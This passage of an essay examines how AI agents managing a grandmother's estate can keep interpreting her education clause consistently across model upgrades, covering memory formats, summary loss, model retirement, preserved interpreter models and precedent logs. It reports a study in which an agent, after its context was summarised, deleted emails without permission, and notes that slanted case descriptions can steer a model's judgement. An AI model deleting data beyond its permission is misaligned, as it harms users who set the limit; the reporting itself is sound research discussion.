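A lawyer or new model deciding a borderline request needs more guidance than "pay for the education of my grandchildren". The grandmother can provide it in an interpretive record, a set of interviews, examples and explanations that she finalizes before her death to show how she wants her mandate read. This is probably the cheapest safeguard against interpretive drift, because it needs neither an old model nor a court, but it helps only if future models can use it.

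Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested part of this by giving one model the memory that another had written and counting how many factual questions it could still answer. Recalling what someone said is much easier than judging what they meant, but a model can't interpret the grandmother's remark about coding schools if it can't find it.

### Writers, readers and four kinds of memory

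Goyal and Ray distinguish the writer, which turns an agent's history into stored memory, from the reader, which later answers questions from that memory. After an upgrade, the new model becomes the reader of files that the old model wrote.

They scripted 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each. Some questions asked for a plain fact, and others involved facts that had changed, contradictions, several linked facts, or one thing with two names. The answers were random codes, so neither model could know them from its training and a program could mark them exactly. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both far smaller than the models an estate would probably use. The researchers compared four formats:

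- **Full transcript:** the reader goes through the whole history for every question.
- **Searchable chunks:** a search program picks the eight passages most similar to the question, and the reader sees only those.
- **Notes:** the writer summarises the history in its own words, within a size limit.
- **Fixed-schema facts:** the writer fills in entries of a set form, such as "Project A, deadline, Friday". The researchers chose the permitted types of entry in advance.

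### Who wrote the notes mattered more than who read them

| Format | Writer | Llama as reader | Qwen as reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | None | 71.2% | 91.1% |
| Searchable chunks | None | 53.5% | 56.5% |
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Fixed-schema facts | Llama | 84.6% | 98.8% |
| Fixed-schema facts | Qwen | 84.5% | 98.8% |

*Share of questions answered correctly, from Goyal and Ray.*

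Changing which model wrote the records made almost no difference to scores when the records were fixed-schema facts, but a large difference when they were notes. Qwen scored 13.3 points lower with Llama's notes than with its own, while Llama scored 9.9 points higher with Qwen's notes than with its own.

Before collecting these results, the researchers planned to test whether inherited notes lowered performance by more than five points on average across both directions. They found no such drop, and performance rose by about 1.5 points on average. But the average is small only because a large gain in one direction and a large loss in the other cancel out. An estate switches from one particular model to another, so its trustee needs the result for that direction.

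Both readers did about equally well with Qwen's notes, and both did worse with Llama's. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, while Llama's kept 64.5% despite taking up more space. Poor note-taking was therefore a bigger problem than how the new model read the notes.

The transcript shows the opposite pattern. Both models had exactly the same text, but Qwen scored 20 points higher on the questions. A new model can therefore give different answers from an unchanged record, even when every question has one right answer.

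Studies of other kinds of notes also found that it matters which model they came from. *MemCollab* (2026) reports that a small model's score on a programming test fell from 42.7% to 34.1% when it used lessons drawn only from a larger model's work. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents benefited from other models' memories, but most from their own. The memories in both studies hold advice on how to work, so the results apply more to an agent's notes on how to manage an estate than to its records of what the dead person wanted.

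### Why rewriting the notes did not repair them

To find where the information disappeared, Goyal and Ray asked the same questions under three conditions. Let *a* be the reader's normal accuracy, *b* its accuracy when someone hands it the right stored item, and *c* its accuracy when someone hands it the original event. The shortfall from a perfect score then splits into three parts:

1 − a = (b − a) + (c − b) + (1 − c).

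For notes, 3.6 points of the 58.4-point shortfall came from failures to find the right note, 46.7 from losses when the writer made the notes, and 8.1 from everything else, including the reader's mistakes. About 80% of the shortfall therefore arose during writing. That is a share of all the missing answers, including those a model missed with its own notes, so it doesn't measure the damage from changing models.

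The researchers then had the new model try to repair the notes it had inherited. A repair succeeded if the new model, using the repaired notes, reached 90% of the score it would get with fresh notes of its own. Rewriting the old notes without the original history failed for all 48 histories in both directions. With the history, Qwen succeeded in 34 of 48 cases, at a median computing cost of about 76 cents. Llama succeeded in none because every attempt hit the output length limit before finishing, though a higher limit might have changed that.

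Even a successful repair was modest. Qwen's own notes were enough to answer only 47% of the questions in the main test, so its target of 90% of that score was roughly 42%. Llama would usually have met its target by leaving Qwen's notes unchanged, since they already scored higher than its own. An operator should keep the old notes when a new model rewrites them, in case the new ones are worse.

### What the first agent's summary would leave out

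Suppose the grandmother records a two-hour interview, and the first estate agent condenses it to a page before knowing what questions a later model will have to answer. *MIGRO* (2026), which describes a memory system meant to outlast any one model, gives a short proof that such a summary can leave out something the later model needs. If two histories have the same summary but the correct answers differ, the later model receives the same text in both cases and can't be guaranteed to get both right, however capable it is.

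Suppose one grandmother told her daughter that private coding schools were a waste of money, and another said she wished she had gone to one. The sentence "She valued education and wanted her grandchildren to earn a living" summarises both interviews fairly. The first agent left out the remark about coding schools because nobody had asked about coding courses at the time. When a grandchild asks for the coding course in 2033, no model can determine from that summary which grandmother it is acting for.

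*MIGRO* therefore keeps the original statements exactly, uses an approximate index to find them, and waits for a question before choosing what to show the model. It tests this on a benchmark of long conversations by passing one memory from a small Qwen model to Mistral and then to Phi, two models from other companies. Mistral scored 45.5% with the inherited memory and 45.2% with one rebuilt from the full history, and Phi scored 49.7% either way. A history of a million tokens, around 750,000 words, took about 1.9 megabytes, so an estate has little reason to summarise just to save storage. *LazyMem* (2026) also waits for a question before making notes, after finding that models did substantially worse with prepared memories than with the original exchanges.

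When their working history grows too long, agents regularly replace it with a summary, which loses some kinds of instruction more often than others. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions in which this happened. The summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The agent could often recover from its files what it was building, but a prohibition might exist only in the conversation.

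In a separate test with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth omitted about two, because each new summary started from an earlier one that had already lost information. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted about half a rule per summary on average, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7 of the three.

An AI agent that has managed an estate for thirty years may have summarised its files many times. Its payments would still appear in the bank records, much as the coding agents' work remained on disk. The signed mandate is also safe if the operator loads it in full each time. The grandmother's spoken cautions, such as "don't make them compete for it", are the most likely to disappear.

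In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the summarising methods they tested kept only 17% of users' standing constraints on average, while Salle and colleagues found that 81% of all instructions survived. The gap probably reflects the test conditions, since Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models and planted a single constraint at the start of a very long text. They also told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. It deleted none in 100 sessions before its context was summarised, but deleted emails without permission in 30 of them afterwards. Copying constraints into a separate list outside the summary preserved over 90% of them.

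The best evidence for summaries comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a study since updated with newer models. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and a model then predicted their answers to a social survey. The model was right 69.4% of the time when given the full transcript and 68.7% when given a bullet-point summary. Removing a random 80% of the transcript reduced accuracy only to 67.1%.

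A summary may be enough to predict someone's general outlook, which shows in many parts of an interview, but it may omit a remark made only once, such as one about coding schools. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) notes that summarising discards exceptions, edge cases and fine distinctions first, and disputes over a will are often about these.

### Facts that travel well and wishes that do not fit

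Fixed-schema facts survived the change of writer well, but they may work less well for the grandmother's whole record. Goyal and Ray had the advantage of building their schema around the kinds of event in their own histories. The grandmother doesn't know what a grandchild will ask for in 2050, so she can't create an entry for it. Goyal and Ray also point out that the readers searched the facts differently from the notes, so the format alone may not explain the whole difference in scores.

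Several of Hu and Long's Christian participants said that the agent could speak about them but never as them. A fixed entry can record that rule well, and different models would probably apply it in much the same way. Another participant asked the agent to look after their photographs forever, adding, "If a picture of me is bad, fix it." An entry such as "photographs, correction, permitted" would preserve the permission but not the participant's idea of a bad picture. Twenty photographs that the person had corrected, stored beside the originals, would be a much better guide to that idea.

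The education clause has the same difficulty. "Coding courses, permitted, yes" omits whether the grandmother agreed gladly or reluctantly, why she agreed, and whether she would still pay if it left less for a cousin's degree. It may also make a passing remark look like a firm rule. This format holds up best when the model is replaced, but it leaves out much of what the new model would need in a hard case. The transcript preserves her words but leaves more for each new model to interpret.

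The operator can keep more than one kind of record. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) proposes a memory with three layers: the raw dialogue, extracted facts for searching, and a broader understanding to help with reasoning. In *Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory* (2026), short summaries serve only as an index, and a search returns the original conversation. For an estate, the operator could store limits and prohibitions as fixed facts, let the agent write summaries for searching, and require it to check the grandmother's own words before deciding anything borderline.

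### What the grandmother should keep

| Material | How to keep it | Why it helps with the coding course |
|---|---|---|
| Limits, names and prohibitions | Fixed entries that she has checked, each linked to its source | They cap the payment whichever model is in use |
| Interviews | Recording and full transcript | Her tone may show whether she was joking about coding schools |
| Earlier drafts of the clause | Complete and dated, with her reason for each change | A deleted list of approved schools may mean that she wanted more flexibility |
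| Worked examples | The request, her decision and her reason | She may have approved a similar course |
| Reasons for the clause | Her own words, stored beside it | They may show whether she cared more about qualifications or earning a living |
| Payments she made while alive | Receipts, with a note on the circumstances | She may have paid for a nephew's typing course |

The grandmother's drafts need clear dates because an agent might otherwise follow one she rejected. *MIGRO* gives the example of a project budget that changes from 17 to 18 to 19. The current budget is 19, but an agent can also tell what it was at first only if its memory keeps all three figures in order. If the grandmother removed private courses from the clause in 2019 and restored them in 2021, an agent that reversed the two changes would think she had excluded them.

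The rehearsals that Hu and Long designed could supply the worked examples if the system saved both each decision and the person's reaction to it. Borderline cases are the most useful examples. The person's examples and remarks may still conflict, and the new model would need rules of interpretation to decide which should prevail.

The agent must also find the right item. In Goyal and Ray's test, the search program retrieved the necessary evidence about 60% of the time, though they deliberately used a simple one. Such programs rely on an embedding model, which turns each passage into numbers so that similar passages get similar numbers. Replacing the embedding model and converting every passage raised accuracy by 11.9 points. Converting only half of them raised it by 5.0, and nothing warned the user that the two halves didn't match. An agent managing an estate could therefore stop finding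 a letter and change its decision even though the language model, the mandate and the record stayed the same.

A short quiz on the record after each upgrade would catch the worst failures. Goyal and Ray found that scores on 20 questions tracked scores on the other 140 but differed from them by about 10 percentage points on average. They recommend using a short quiz to stop an obviously bad upgrade and a full test to approve one.

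### Finding a remark and knowing that it matters

Interpreting a mandate often means applying something the principal said about another subject. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability. In one example, a user mentions an important exam and a wish to avoid distractions. Much later, the user asks whether to start a new television series. The question doesn't ask about anything said earlier, but a good answer takes the exam into account. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, scored 72% on ordinary questions about long conversations and 26% on questions like this one.

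Newer systems do better on the same test. *JustMem* (2026) reached 62.6%, about double the score of its strongest rival, though it still scored 17 points lower than on ordinary questions. For the grandmother's agent, the relevant passage might be a story about her brother, who left school at fourteen and never found steady work. The story doesn't mention courses or computers, so a search for "coding course" could easily miss it. If she wants it to count, she can say so in a sentence beside the clause.

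A later model may also make better use of the same record. Park and colleagues gave the same interviews to GPT-4o and the newer Claude Opus 5.5, and Opus predicted 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points more of the survey answers, depending on the material it had. The advantage disappeared when they corrected for how much each model's answers varied between runs, so the newer model may mainly have been more consistent.

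The results were worse for games in which participants shared or kept real cash. The interviews didn't help the model predict what they did. Its average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.28 with an interview and 0.27 with only facts such as age and gender. People's accounts of their values may be a poor guide to how they spend, which is a good reason to include the grandmother's actual payments. The judge in the Plasterer case relied partly on the fact that the grandmother had helped pay for boarding school.

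### The privacy cost of a full record

The fullest record is the most intrusive. A grandmother explaining her will might mention one son's debts, a daughter's divorce and her own illness. Her children may never have agreed to let her store their secrets, even if she is willing to store her own. Hu and Long never publish their interview transcripts, because they discuss grief, private memories and named third parties. Their participants can also withdraw and delete their wills, which a dead person can't do.

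Recordings reveal more than people expect. Using only the interviews, Park and colleagues' model identified which political party participants supported about as consistently as the participants did when asked twice, two weeks apart. If an AI agent managing an estate uses a hosted model, then whenever the agent consults the record, the provider may receive parts of it. The agent might also repeat the grandmother's remark about a son's debts when explaining to that son's child why it refused a request.

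Goyal and Ray recommend keeping an encrypted copy of the original history, where policy allows, with limited access and a clear deletion schedule. That schedule is hard to set for an estate, because the youngest grandchild may not apply for forty years. Deleting the history sooner would protect the family but leave later models with notes they can't repair.

The grandmother can reduce the conflict by recording less about people and more about purposes. An hour-long recording of her explaining what she means by "education", with thirty invented requests as examples, would probably help the agent interpret the clause more than a life story would, and it need not name anyone. If her reason is personal, such as a fear that one grandson would gamble the money, she could explain it in a sealed letter to the human trustee and tell the agent only to refer that grandson's requests to the trustee.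 The trustee's successor would also need the letter, and the grandson might one day ask a court to let him read it.

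## Keeping the original model as the interpreter

However complete the grandmother's record is, each new model has to interpret it again. The estate could avoid this by preserving a model along with the record. While she is alive, the grandmother would test one model until she is satisfied with how it interprets her education clause. After her death, newer models would handle schools and payments but refer any question about the clause's meaning to the original model. Its interpretation would not change with updates because its weights would stay fixed.

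### The argument for a preserved judge

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make the fullest argument for keeping the original model as the interpreter in *AGI and Lock-in*, though they write about institutions far larger than an estate. They ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could keep an institution pursuing the same goals for millions of years.

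The argument starts from the limits of writing, since nobody can work out from the Bible what its writers would have thought about a technology they never imagined. An AI system could preserve much more, because it could first spend a long time discussing edge cases with the people whose goals it is meant to serve. Error correction and copies in several places would then keep the stored system unchanged. When a dispute arose, the institution would start a fresh copy, which has had no chance to drift, explain the situation and ask for a judgement. The systems doing the daily work would follow that judgement. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay that restates the argument, compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means.

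The comparison overstates the authority of an estate's preserved model. Madison and Hamilton helped to write the Constitution, whereas the model would only be a reader the grandmother had tested. Its authority comes from those tests, which can't prove much. A model that gets 14% of such questions wrong still has about a 5% chance of matching all twenty of the answers she kept back. With a hundred answers, a model that gets 3% wrong would have about the same chance of matching them all.

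Finnveden and his co-authors also give their institution powers that no family has. It owns its computers, and if it fears drift enough, it can halt technological progress so that unforeseen cases stop arising. They are confident that the institution can store information but less certain that it can prevent drift. Storage is already a problem for an estate, because a company usually owns the model.

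### Anthropic keeps the weights but not the service

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) comes closest to what the grandmother needs. On 4 November 2025 the company promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen from other labs, but that much remained to be done on access to the old models.

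The estate would need that access, but the promise doesn't include it. Anthropic still retires models because, it says, the cost and complexity of serving them to the public grow roughly in line with their number. Under its schedule, *Model deprecations*, it gives at least 60 days' notice, after which requests to the model fail. It retired the version of Claude Opus 4.1 dated 5 August 2025 exactly a year later. The company hopes to make past models available again "at some point".

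Anthropic has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model retired on 5 January 2026 but remains open to paying users of the chat service and, on request, through the API. Anthropic chose it partly because so many users and researchers were fond of it, and does not commit to doing the same for other models. An estate that relied on Opus 3 could apply for access with a fair chance of success, but one that relied on Opus 4.1 would have no way to question its interpreter, even though that model still exists.

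The promise is also a public statement rather than a contract with any estate. It leaves open what happens to the weights if the company closes, which matters because a trust for grandchildren may easily run for fifty years.

Even a current model can become unavailable. The US government pulled Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*), and the dispute lasted weeks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. A university's fee deadline could fall within such a gap.

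### How other providers retire models

Other providers retire models about as quickly and make no comparable promise about the weights in their retirement notices. Google Cloud describes retired Gemini models as "permanently deactivated", and two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro each lasted exactly one year. Microsoft, which hosts models from OpenAI and others, normally retires a model 18 months after its full launch and grants no extensions. On some types of service, it then moves customers to a replacement automatically, as in March 2026, when it moved them from two versions of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1.

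Microsoft lets an operator turn off automatic upgrades, in which case the agent's calls to the model return errors from the retirement date. This setting is safer for an interpreter because the agent can pass the question to the trustee when it receives an error, whereas it may mistake a substitute model's answer for the original's.

Fine-tuned models remain available longer than ordinary ones. If a law firm had trained the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on the grandmother's papers, Microsoft would run the fine-tuned model until 1 October 2027, 18 months after the ordinary version retired. But a model that a settlor trains to act as trustee might well remain available for less than 18 months after the settlor dies.

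Developers usually guard against silent updates by specifying a dated version of a model, but that version can still be retired. On 23 October 2026 OpenAI switched off several dated versions of GPT-4 and o1 in its API, which affected developers who had written those names into their code, according to Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026). Some versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 follow on 14 January 2027. Batista warns that the recommended replacements may answer differently.

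Public protest can delay a model's retirement. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, restored it when some paying users objected, and retired it there on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Assistants that people had built on retired models moved automatically to newer ones, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. People who have died can't object to a retirement, and a few hundred estates would hardly affect the usage figures.

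### A copy that the estate owns

The grandmother can avoid this dependence by choosing a model whose weights anyone can download, as Kang and colleagues did for their experiment. One of their models, Gemma4-31B, has about 31 billion weights, which take up about 62 gigabytes at two bytes each. That fits on a cheap drive, so the trustee could keep copies in several buildings. The trustee could check whether a copy was intact by comparing its fingerprint with one recorded before her death.

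Running the model would also be cheap, because the estate would rarely need it. Ten borderline requests a year, with 40 one-minute runs for each, would take less than seven hours. If a suitable machine rents for $5 an hour, the annual cost is about $33.

Age is a bigger problem than cost. The software that loads the weights must still work on computers in 2060, so the trustee should store that software too and test it every year. The model's licence must allow this use, and the grandmother must run her rehearsals on the model she intends to keep. If she preferred a closed model, her tests of it are little evidence of how the downloadable one will behave.

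### Dividing the work on the education clause

In 2033 a grandchild asks for the coding course. The work might divide like this:

| Question | Who answers |
|---|---|
| Is the school genuine and the invoice correct? | The new model |
| What does the course teach, and who accepts its certificate? | The new model, citing its sources |
| Does "education" in the clause include a course like this? | The original model, given her record and the facts |
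| Is the payment within the yearly limit? | Ordinary software |
| Should the trust pay if the two models disagree? | The human trustee |

Finnveden and his co-authors see an advantage in having one central interpreter. The other systems don't need to understand the goal fully, as long as they consult the interpreter when something is unclear. But a new model that has drifted may not treat the coding course as unclear, and so may never consult the interpreter about it. The mandate should therefore specify when the new model must do so, such as for every refusal and every first payment to a new kind of school.

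Keeping the original model running would be useful even if it had no authority over payments, because testing whether a changed reading comes from new facts or from the new model requires running the old one.

### New institutions and slanted descriptions

The original model learned nothing about the world after its training. By 2050, young people might study with subscription AI tutors, and universities might only set the examinations. A model from 2026 could mistake the subscription for a software purchase and refuse to pay for it, although the grandmother would have recognised it as schooling once someone explained.

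Someone therefore has to explain the case to the original model, and their wording can influence its answer. The coding course could truthfully be described as "an unaccredited twelve-week course sold by a private company" or as "full-time training that most employers accept in place of a degree". If the original model approves 30% of the time on the first description and 80% on the second, whoever writes the description largely decides the case. A new model that had become more generous would tend to write the second. Its drift would then affect the decision, even though the record would show that the interpreter the grandmother chose had approved the payment.

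A downloadable interpreter makes this worse, because a grandchild can run the same model at home, try two hundred descriptions and submit the most successful one.

Finnveden and his co-authors anticipate part of the problem. They would wake several fresh copies, give each the evidence and arguments in a different order, and let the copies comment on how to brief the others. They would suspect drift if a judgement changed with the order of the arguments. An estate could use a simpler procedure, in which the trustee fills in a fact sheet on the course's length, cost, content and recognition, with the same headings for every request. The grandchild and the trustee would each add a statement of at most 200 words, and the grandchild's would come first in half the runs. If the order changes the answer, a person should decide.

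This doesn't remove all the influence, because someone also has to choose which parts of a long record the original model sees. Newer models may be better at finding a relevant remark, such as the story about the grandmother's brother, but letting them choose gives them another way to influence the answer.

### Variation between runs and permanent mistakes

A frozen model still answers the same borderline request differently from run to run. If it approves the coding course in 60% of runs, a single run gives the minority answer 40% of the time. Taking the majority of 21 runs reduces that to about 17%, and the majority of 101 runs to about 2%. The trustee should still see the count as well as the answer, because a count such as 61 of 101 shows how closely the runs were split.

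How the agent reads a clause depends on the service that runs the model as well as on the model's weights. In October 2026, Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls how random the choice of words is, from the newest version of its API. An operator who had tested the clause at a low temperature could not repeat that test on the new version. Along with the model, the estate needs to preserve the standing prompt, the search program and the settings, including whether reasoning was on.

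Repetition can't correct a settled misreading. If the original treats music lessons as a hobby, it will refuse them in nearly all of 101 runs, and for every grandchild until the trust ends. The question is whether replacing the model would do better. Let c be the chance that a replacement repairs a wrong reading, and s the chance that it spoils a right one. After many replacements, the share of right readings tends to

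c / (c + s).

If the original model reads 85% of borderline cases as the grandmother would have, replacing it does better in the long run only if the new model is more than about 5.7 times as likely to repair a wrong reading as to spoil a right one (c/s > 0.85/0.15). That might be true of simple oversights, but it is much less plausible for the meaning of "education". Nobody has measured either probability for an estate.

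The original model's mistakes are permanent, but they are at least predictable. Once a family finds receipts showing that the grandmother paid for piano lessons, the trustee can write one standing correction, and no later model update will undo it.

### Treating the answer as evidence

These weaknesses are good reasons not to let the original model decide alone. Its answer can still shift the trustee's opinion by an amount that depends on how well it did in her tests. Say the trustee thinks it equally likely that the grandmother would have paid or refused. If the original gives her answer 85% of the time in both kinds of case, its approval raises the chance that she would have paid to

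0.85 / (0.85 + 0.15) = 85%.

If a flattering description would make it approve 60% of the requests she would have refused, its approval is worth much less:

0.85 / (0.85 + 0.60) = 59%.

Asking the preserved model a hundred times doesn't provide a hundred independent readings, because every run shares the same weights and the same misunderstandings. A second preserved model that she had also tested would add more evidence, especially if it came from another developer.

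The trustee could pay when the original and current models both approve, and look more closely when they differ. Their agreement is still weak evidence if the current model wrote the description.

A family that depends on a hosted model should plan for its shutdown. Sixty days is enough time to give it several hundred invented requests, each worded in more than one way, and to save its answers and reasons. The saved answers won't cover a kind of school that nobody thought to ask about, but the family can still read them when the model is no longer running anywhere.

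## Rules of interpretation and logs of past decisions

A family that doesn't want one preserved model to decide what "education" means for fifty years could let the models change but limit how they read the clause. The grandmother can add rules of interpretation to her mandate, such as an instruction to read general words broadly. After her death, the agent can keep a precedent log, which records its past readings and the reasons for them, and later models have to follow that log.

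### Why fixed words leave a choice

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general words have a core of clear meaning and a vague fringe. He thought better drafting can't remove the fringe, because people who write rules don't know what situations will arise and haven't decided what they would want in situations they never imagined. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, applies the argument to AI models that have to follow written principles. In the grandmother's clause, university fees are in the core of "education" and the coding course is in the fringe. She may never have formed an opinion about such courses. If so, no evidence will reveal what she meant, and whoever applies the clause has to choose.

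Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured how consistently models make such choices. They used 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. A model condensed each case into its facts and the best arguments for each side, and changed the names so that other models would not recognise it. The researchers then asked each of three models every question 20 times, with the randomness set as low as possible. Claude 3.5 contradicted itself at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

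A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them; the model had weighed the arguments differently. A trustee who checks only whether the agent's reasoning is sound could therefore approve either answer about the coding course. Only 24 questions led all three models to contradict themselves, so a clause that gets consistent answers when the grandmother tests it on one model may get contradictory answers from its replacement.

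Those models are now old, and newer ones are much more consistent when a question has a right answer. According to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models gave the same answer five times out of five on 92% to 97% of official questions from the US law school admission test. They usually repeated their few mistakes too. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a contract supported, contradicted or did not mention a statement, using four formats for each request and running each format three times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all twelve times for 28 of 30 statements, but six of those 28 answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 was consistent on only 25 statements, and one of those 25 answers was wrong. A model that always gives the same answer about the coding course may therefore still have misread the clause.

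Contested questions remain difficult for models. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of leading models on hard questions from real cases. All of them gave unstable answers when the researchers changed legally irrelevant details, such as the order of the parties or arguments. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, found the same weakness in older models by asking about 138 insurance disputes in nine phrasings. They warn that someone with a stake in the answer could exploit this instability.

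*Judge AI* (2026) reports the closest case to a change of model in an estate. Its researchers had found no sign that an earlier model favoured a sympathetic party, even after trying many prompts to provoke this. When they repeated the experiment with newer models, half of those that could take in the full case materials showed a sympathy effect. If an estate's agent were moved to one of these models, it might start favouring the grandchild with the most sympathetic story when deciding on payments.

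### Rewriting a rule or prescribing how to read it

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of reducing such disagreement. The study used 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and 5,000 real conversations between people and chatbots. Models judged whether the chatbot's response complied with a rule.

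The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the readers answers yes, then

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is 0 when all the readers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The readers were five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, so a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested.

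For the first remedy, the researchers left the rule unchanged and told every model how to read it. They wrote twelve methods, mostly adapted from the canons that US judges use. For example, one method is to treat anything a rule doesn't cover as outside it, and another is to give general words their full general meaning. They tried each method on the five rules that divided the panel most.

| Rule | No method | Best of the twelve | Worst of the twelve |
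|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise equality and protection from discrimination | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Make few unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

*Average disagreement among five models, from He and colleagues.*

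The best method of interpretation reduced disagreement by between a quarter and a third, but no method was best for every rule. Treating uncovered matters as outside the rule lowered disagreement on the rule about assumptions from 0.59 to 0.41 but raised it slightly on the rule about human control. Without a method, all five models tended to read rules broadly, though to different degrees, and most read a few rules narrowly. How an agent reads a clause with no rules of interpretation therefore depends on the tendencies of the model in use.

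The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, acted as twelve readers by applying each of the twelve methods in turn, and a smaller model proposed new wordings to make these readers agree. On five other rules, average disagreement fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. This doesn't prove that rewriting works better, even though the reductions look far larger than those in the table, because the two experiments used different rules and different kinds of readers.

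Rewriting a rule can also produce agreement by changing what the rule requires. One rule required the chatbot to discourage and oppose torture. The new version required it not to promote or condone torture, which a response can satisfy by never mentioning the subject. Most of the seven people who checked the new wordings thought this one kept the original meaning. They judged less favorably an automatic rewrite that turned a rule about long-term risks to humanity into a demand for a song or rhyme about safety.

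The grandmother could do the same while she is alive, by rewording the clause wherever her rehearsals on different models give different answers. "Pay university fees only" would remove nearly all disagreement, but it would probably also exclude much of what she wanted to pay for, so she has to approve each change herself. She can't do that after she dies, but a prescribed method can stay in the mandate and apply to every later model.

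### Rules she could leave behind

The canons give opposite answers on the coding course. If anything the clause doesn't cover falls outside it, the agent should refuse, because the clause doesn't mention private courses. If general words have their full meaning, it should pay. An instruction to "interpret this sensibly" would leave that choice to the model, so the grandmother needs to choose a method and say what takes priority when her records conflict. Her rules might be:

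1. Follow my worked examples first, then my written reasons, then remarks I made in conversation.
2. If two records of the same kind conflict, follow the later one.
3. Read "education" broadly. I left out a list of schools on purpose.
4. Judge a course by what it offers when someone asks for it, not by what existed when I signed.
5. If fewer than 17 of 21 runs agree, ask the trustee.

The fourth rule suits models better than its opposite. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested models on cases that fell under either the current or an earlier version of a law. All nine model configurations in the main test scored above 0.70 on cases under the current version and below 0.25 on cases under the earlier one. The newer GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models also did worse on the earlier version. Those tests concerned statutes, but a model asked to apply the 2020 meaning of "education" could make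 the same mistake. If the grandmother wants the old meaning, she should write it out instead of giving a date.

She should also test several models with and without each rule. In the experiment by He and colleagues, a method that helped with one rule sometimes made another less predictable.

### How precedent narrows the choice

Under a system of precedent, a court follows earlier decisions in similar cases, including some that its judges would have decided differently. Only the reason on which the earlier decision depended, called the *ratio decidendi*, is binding. Anything else the judge said is *obiter dictum*, which may persuade later courts but doesn't bind them. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) lists telling the two apart among the main difficulties for AI in judging.

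Suppose the estate's agent refuses the coding course in 2031 because it leads to no recognised qualification, and adds that a language school would probably fail for the same reason. The lack of a qualification is the binding reason, while the comment about language schools is incidental because nobody had asked for one. In 2033 a cousin applies for the same course. If the state now recognises the course's certificate, the agent can distinguish the earlier case (point to a relevant difference) and approve the course, but it has to refuse again if only the model has changed.

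A list of payments and refusals without reasons couldn't show a later model which facts mattered. Caputo recounts Hart's example of a father who takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son to copy him. The boy can't tell which parts of the act matter. Similarly, a model that sees only "coding course, refused" can't tell whether the objection was to the price, the company or the missing qualification.

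Caputo compares two legal theorists who disagree about what should guide the next decision. Ronald Dworkin thought that a judge should find the readings that fit past decisions, then choose the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Cass Sunstein preferred to reason by analogy from particular cases, which lets people agree on a result without agreeing on a theory. Sunstein's approach is safer for an estate, since Dworkin's second step would let each new model apply its own idea of what is morally best. But analogies need a standard for which similarities count, as Sunstein later accepted. The grandmother can supply one by listing the features of a course that matter to her.

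Researchers at the University of Washington have designed something similar for AI models in general. Experts name the features that affect their judgement of a case, a model writes versions of the case that vary those features, and members of the public judge the responses. Caputo reports that nobody had used the resulting collection to train a model when he wrote.

### Whether models follow past decisions

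Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested whether current models follow a log of past decisions. They paraphrased nine real company and government policies and wrote 65 borderline requests under them for refunds, repairs and the like. They gave a model each request along with three nearly identical past cases. They then changed the recorded decisions in those cases from "deny" to "approve" and left everything else the same.

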